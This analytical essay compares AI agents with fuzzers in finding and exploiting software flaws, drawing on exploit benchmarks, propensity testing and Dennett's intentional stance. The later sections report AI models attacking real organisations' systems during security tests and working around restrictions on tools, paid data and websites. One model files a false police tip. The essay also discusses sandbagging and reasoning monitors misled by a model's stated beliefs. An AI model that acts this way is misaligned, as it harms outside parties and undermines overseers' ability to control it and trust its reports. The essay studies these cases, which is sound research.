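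flyingpenguin concludes that without the top two bugs, Mythos Preview is indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6. This goes too far. Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of those attempts, and the system card reports that it continued to outperform the older models. The post also compares the 250 attempts unfavourably with the number of mutations AFL makes in a millisecond, but each attempt was a whole effort to build an attack, and AFL does not build attacks.

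After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspect that Sonnet 4.6 had identified the same two bugs as promising but couldn't develop them into exploits. flyingpenguin argues that the newer model's advantage is therefore only in mechanical follow-through, which software has helped contest teams with for a decade. If that is right, the Firefox result is weak evidence of better judgement about flaws, but still good evidence about exploit writing, which is mostly follow-through.

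The missing defences matter most when judging how dangerous the model is. An attacker who takes over Firefox's JavaScript engine is still inside the browser's sandbox and needs another flaw to get out. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview's successful attacks fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, while all of Opus 4.6's failed.

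Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit for a complete browser, which combined four flaws and escaped both layers of its sandbox. They withheld the details because the flaws were unpatched, so outsiders could not check the claim at the time. According to the system card, however, an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox in an external tester's trial. The model also failed to turn a flaw it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, into a working exploit.

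### Finding and exploiting as separate skills

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not say how much better the model was at finding flaws, because companies had also begun spending far more on looking for them.

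The two skills are easier to tell apart in a later model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reported in July 2026 that on Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 was nearly as good as the company's strongest model at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. Anthropic blocks exploit writing in the released version of Opus 5. If that restriction affected the test at all, the difference in skill is smaller than the scores suggest.

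Progress on exploits since the spring looks steadier than the jump to Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos 5, released in June, as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on all four tests in the table. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws.

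### A new task or an old one done reliably

Agents clearly pass the test of range when compared with a fuzzer alone. More processors would give AFL more crashes, but no exploits. The case is weaker when agents are compared with all earlier automation, including Mayhem. Agents add generality. Mayhem's designers built it to write exploits for a simplified computer, while Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

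The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is different, because both models do the same task. Heelan's agents were already writing exploits in January with a model older than Opus 4.6, though on an easier target. In the Firefox test, two successes in 250 attempts would mean that Opus 4.6 needed 125 attempts per exploit, compared with about 1.4 for Mythos Preview. One attempt with Mythos Preview would then be worth about 90 with Opus 4.6. By flyingpenguin's figures, Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so if both models used the same number of tokens per attempt, an exploit would cost about 18 times as much with Opus 4.6.

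A difference in degree predicts a constant like this one, k, but it doesn't seem to hold as the budget grows. Wang and colleagues gave both models up to six hours per flaw in ExploitGym. Opus 4.6 stopped at about 15 exploits within the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones well after two hours. One objection is that Opus 4.6 might have done better with many fresh attempts than with one long one.

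Exploits in ExploitGym also cost less with the stronger models. Including failed attempts, each exploit cost about $1,300 with Opus 4.6 and about $260 with GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 spent more per attempt. An unreliable exploit is less useful to an attacker, who may get only one chance to use it. For one of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost always. Lee had once discussed the approach it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

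## Whether the model's intent or inner workings matter

Anyone who doubts the V8 exploit that Claude Mythos Preview wrote can run it and see whether it works, without a theory of what went on inside the model. Flaws can be checked the same way. If a file makes the photo viewer write past the end of its memory block, a sanitizer reports the illegal access, and the report is equally correct whether the file came from a language model or a random number generator.

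If the only issue is the power to find flaws, a model's intent seems irrelevant. The history of fuzzing supports this view. Before Barton Miller's students wrote their generator, rain on a telephone line crashed UNIX programs by garbling their input. OSS-Fuzz has since found thousands of vulnerabilities with tools that have no intent. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power likewise doesn't depend on the inner workings of whatever does the searching.

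The argument is sound for results that someone can check by running a program, but less clear-cut for logic bugs. When curl sends a cookie to the wrong place, a maintainer has to decide what curl should have done, and will probably rely partly on the reasons given in the report. The maintainer is still judging those reasons, not the model's intent or inner workings. But the argument covers only flaws that a system has already found, and leaves open how the system will do on other software, whether it did its best in a test, and what else it may do as it works.

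### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Researchers who test AI models separate capability, what a model can do when someone directs it, from propensity, what it tends to do unasked. The distinction entered evaluation work largely through *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which proposed testing separately whether a model can cause extreme harm and whether it tends to. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes discovering vulnerabilities, writing exploits and making good decisions inside a network while evading detection. To test propensity, researchers check, for example, whether a model pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down.

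Shevlane and colleagues recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. A developer can apply this rule without knowing the model's intentions, because a criminal who intends harm can use the model to cause it.

A model's ability to attack and its tendency to do so without permission can also change separately. In a simulated exercise that gave models the chance to attack computers outside their assigned target, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1. Yet Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on all four of the company's exploit-writing tests.

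A fuzzer has capability but hardly any propensity, since it does nothing until someone starts it and chooses its target. The distinction is less clear for an agent. Shevlane and colleagues treat goal-directedness as partly a capability, because a model that can't pursue goals effectively will make little progress toward a harmful one.

### Saying that a program "tries" to break in

Security researchers routinely write that an agent "tries" to escape a sandbox or "wants" to confirm a suspicion. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains how to use such words without first settling what a system is like inside. He distinguishes three ways of predicting behaviour. From the physical stance, one calculates what an object will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set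 an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. People playing against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance, because following the program's calculations would take far too long.

The design stance works better for AFL. Someone who thinks of AFL as wanting to get past a password check would expect it to keep a guess with half the letters right, but AFL throws that guess away, as anyone who knows its rule for keeping files would predict.

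The design stance gives little practical help with an agent, since nobody can predict its next action by inspecting billions of numerical weights. But suppose an observer thinks the agent suspects that the photo viewer doesn't check a picture's stated size. The observer can predict that the agent will soon write a file with a false size and, if the file fails to load, look for the reason. In this sense, an agent tries to break in if blocking one route leads it to look for another. Saying so doesn't imply that the agent experiences or feels anything.

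Dennett also held that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers disagree. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no intelligence. A security researcher can use the intentional stance to predict an agent's behaviour without taking a side in this dispute.

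The stance doesn't require anyone to accept a model's account of its beliefs. Anthropic relied on such an account after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

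The researchers reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that its environment was real should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

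Attributing a mistaken belief about authorisation to Opus 4.7 therefore predicts its behaviour fairly well, but attributing a belief in the simulation to Mythos 5 predicts its behaviour badly. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding work, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. Analysis of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. The researchers learned most of what they did about its "beliefs" by changing the evidence and observing its behaviour, which is the method that follows from Dennett's approach.

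### Familiar and unfamiliar software

Block's machine would fail at the first remark missing from its table. This is a good reason to care about a model's inner workings, even if all that matters is its power to find flaws. Suppose one model works out what code does, and another compares code with examples it remembers. They might find the same flaws in Firefox, whose source code has been public for decades, but perform very differently on a pacemaker's software.

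Schneier and Lie (2026) write in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as major browsers, the Linux kernel and widely used open-source projects. They expect Mythos Preview to be least able to find or exploit flaws in industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and older embedded systems without special preparation. They add that an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the missing knowledge and use the model's reasoning to find or exploit the flaws.

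Their argument is based on how language models behave in general, not on a test of medical or industrial software. One reader objected that software in these fields is typically so insecure that a weaker model than Mythos may be able to find its flaws. A model could be worse at reading a hospital device's code than a browser's code and still find more flaws in the device.

Results from AISI's cyber ranges give a little support to Schneier and Lie's view. Mythos Preview completed the simulated company network twice as often as the simulated industrial control system. But the two ranges differ in much more than familiarity, and with only ten attempts at each, the gap could easily be due to chance.

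The fuzzer AFL produced a valid JPEG without any information about images, and it would treat an obscure medical format the same way. But someone has to get the software running under test and connect it to a harness, which may be difficult for a device that depends on special hardware. On unfamiliar software, an agent's lead over a fuzzer could therefore shrink if the main obstacle is knowledge of the format, or grow if it is access to the machine.

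### What zero-days rule out

A model that finds a zero-day can't have memorised the flaw from the software makers' bug reports or patches, because the makers didn't know about it. This doesn't quite rule out memorisation, because someone may have described the flaw on an obscure forum, or fixed it in a separate copy of the code, without the makers noticing.

More importantly, a new flaw can be a familiar type of mistake that appears in a new place. Park and Yun's agents looked for such repetitions in V8, and Stenberg has seen no new kind of flaw among the many that AI tools found in curl. A model that had memorised every common type of mistake, and could recognise each one in unfamiliar code, would find many zero-days. The model may also be familiar with the surrounding program, even if the flaw is new. FFmpeg's source code, for example, was public for many years before Mythos Preview examined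 it.

Repaired code is a better test of whether a model follows what code does. The vulnerable and repaired versions of a function often differ by a single check, so a model that responds to the code's general appearance will flag both as vulnerable. De Wachter and colleagues' small model could barely distinguish the two, and Fort's models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function in most runs. Schneier and Lie mention the same weakness and complain that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms before people filtered its output.

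These results suggest that weaker models rely heavily on resemblance, though the way testers use a model also matters. When Fort's program made the models review their own findings, these false alarms almost disappeared. Some discoveries by stronger models are hard to explain by resemblance alone. The OpenBSD flaw, for example, depended on how two separate mistakes interacted. In the Java experiment, a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved some paths from details in the code and others from general knowledge.

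Human experts also combine remembered patterns with reasoning, and nobody discounts their findings for that reason. But the distinction between remembered patterns and reasoning matters for forecasting. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that evaluators eventually study a model's weights and internal activity as well as its behaviour. If such analysis could show that a model tracks whether a program has checked a value, whatever the program is for, this would be a reason to expect its skill to carry over to pacemaker software. Evaluators could also test the model on pacemaker software directly, but they can't test it on every kind of software in advance.

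### Scores that depend on willingness

A test score reflects what a model did, which may be less than it could have done. If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and solves a share s of the rest, its score is (1 − r)s. In Kassianik and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the hacking challenges at first and 87.2% after the developer verified the testers' account. If the verification changed only the model's willingness, the model attempted about 11% of the challenges in the first run.

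A model that refuses at the outset also does no better with more compute. Anyone who used its results to estimate k, the agent's advantage per unit of compute, would be measuring the developer's safety rules.

Testers usually respond to refusals by running models without the safeguards of their released versions, which according to Anthropic is standard practice in security evaluations. This makes refusals less common but doesn't guarantee that a model performs at its best. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could make it perform much better. They also warn that a model able to recognise a test could deliberately behave well during it. A related possibility, called sandbagging, is that a model deliberately does badly to hide an ability.

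Fuzzers have a version of the GPT-3 problem, in that a test can understate what they can do. Jazzer, for example, might have found more of the Java flaws with better preparation. But AFL applies the same rules whether a researcher is evaluating it or a criminal is using it, and anyone can confirm this by reading its source code. Nobody can yet confirm the same about a language model with comparable confidence by inspecting its weights.

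This objection weakens claims about what agents can't do, but not claims that they can do what fuzzers can't. A working exploit proves that the model could write it under those conditions, whatever its motives. A failure proves much less, because the model may have refused. Mythos Preview's successes in ExploitBench are therefore firmer evidence than Claude Opus 4.6's failures, although Opus 4.6 probably wasn't refusing, since it made some progress.

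Propensity is harder to measure than capability. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation. They were right, so the researchers are cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world. A test of exploit writing doesn't have this problem, because code that breaks into a private copy of a program will generally break into an identical copy elsewhere.

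### Agents choose their own steps

A person decides beforehand what kind of action a fuzzer can take. If the harness passes files to a picture decoder, then after a trillion runs the fuzzer will only have passed files to that decoder. It can still cause damage, for instance by making a program fill a disk with junk, and someone who types the wrong address could aim it at another person's server. An agent, by contrast, receives a goal and a set of tools, and decides for itself which actions to take to reach the goal.

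In 2026, several models took steps nobody had asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups its cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and found a way past it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the incidents it had reported in July and September, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

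The task did not have to involve hacking. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when, on 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. A program that fills in forms at random could also have filled in this one, but it would be unlikely to produce a plausible tip.

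More serious cases occurred in security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it did in all such tests at the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to OpenAI models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

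These rates apply to particular situations. After finding the fourth of its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests and training runs and found no further case of similar or worse severity. That result is too reassuring, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little opportunity to cause such an incident. The 9.2 million transcripts flagged for closer review are a fairer basis, though many had nothing to do with hacking. A behaviour can be very rare overall and still common when a model has a hard security task, open internet access and no permitted solution.

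### Risk, responsibility and the power to find flaws

The willingness to look for another way also helps agents find and exploit flaws. ExploitGym didn't count the attacks in which Mythos Preview used a different flaw from the one it was given, but a company testing its own software would have welcomed them. Whether such a step is resourceful or improper depends on what the agent has permission to do. In the four incidents Anthropic examined, no instruction stated which systems the model could attack.

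An AI system that chooses its own steps can find flaws that it would otherwise miss. FuzzingBrain V2, for example, built its own harness for a text-conversion library and found an overflow that the existing harness could not expose. Counting flaws measures this benefit without considering the system's intent, but it doesn't measure the risk that the same system will attack a stranger's server on another task.

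This differs sharply from AFL, and less so from Mayhem, which decided for itself how to attack and patch programs but only by methods its designers had built in. The difference is one of kind if what matters is who decides which sorts of action a system may take. A person decides this before a fuzzer runs, whereas in an agent with general tools the model decides it during the run, within whatever limits people have set.

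Those limits can make an agent more like a fuzzer. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview in a container without internet access, where it could do little harm to outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that none of the unreleased models it recently evaluated inside its own isolation tools had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models did use several configuration mistakes, but did not compromise outside systems by doing so. Isolation works only if people set it up correctly, which they had not done in the four incidents.

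Monitoring is harder when the model's stated reasons are unreliable. Anthropic tested monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. But the company's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

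If a fuzzer damages someone else's system, responsibility usually falls on the person who chose the target. In the four incidents, an outside partner had built the tests, a configuration error had opened the connection, and Anthropic had trained the models and run them without their usual safeguards. Anthropic at first described the events as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models' biased reasoning and recklessness had also contributed. The system's owner suffers the same harm under either description, but the remedy differs. Engineers can quickly close an open connection, whereas Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause.
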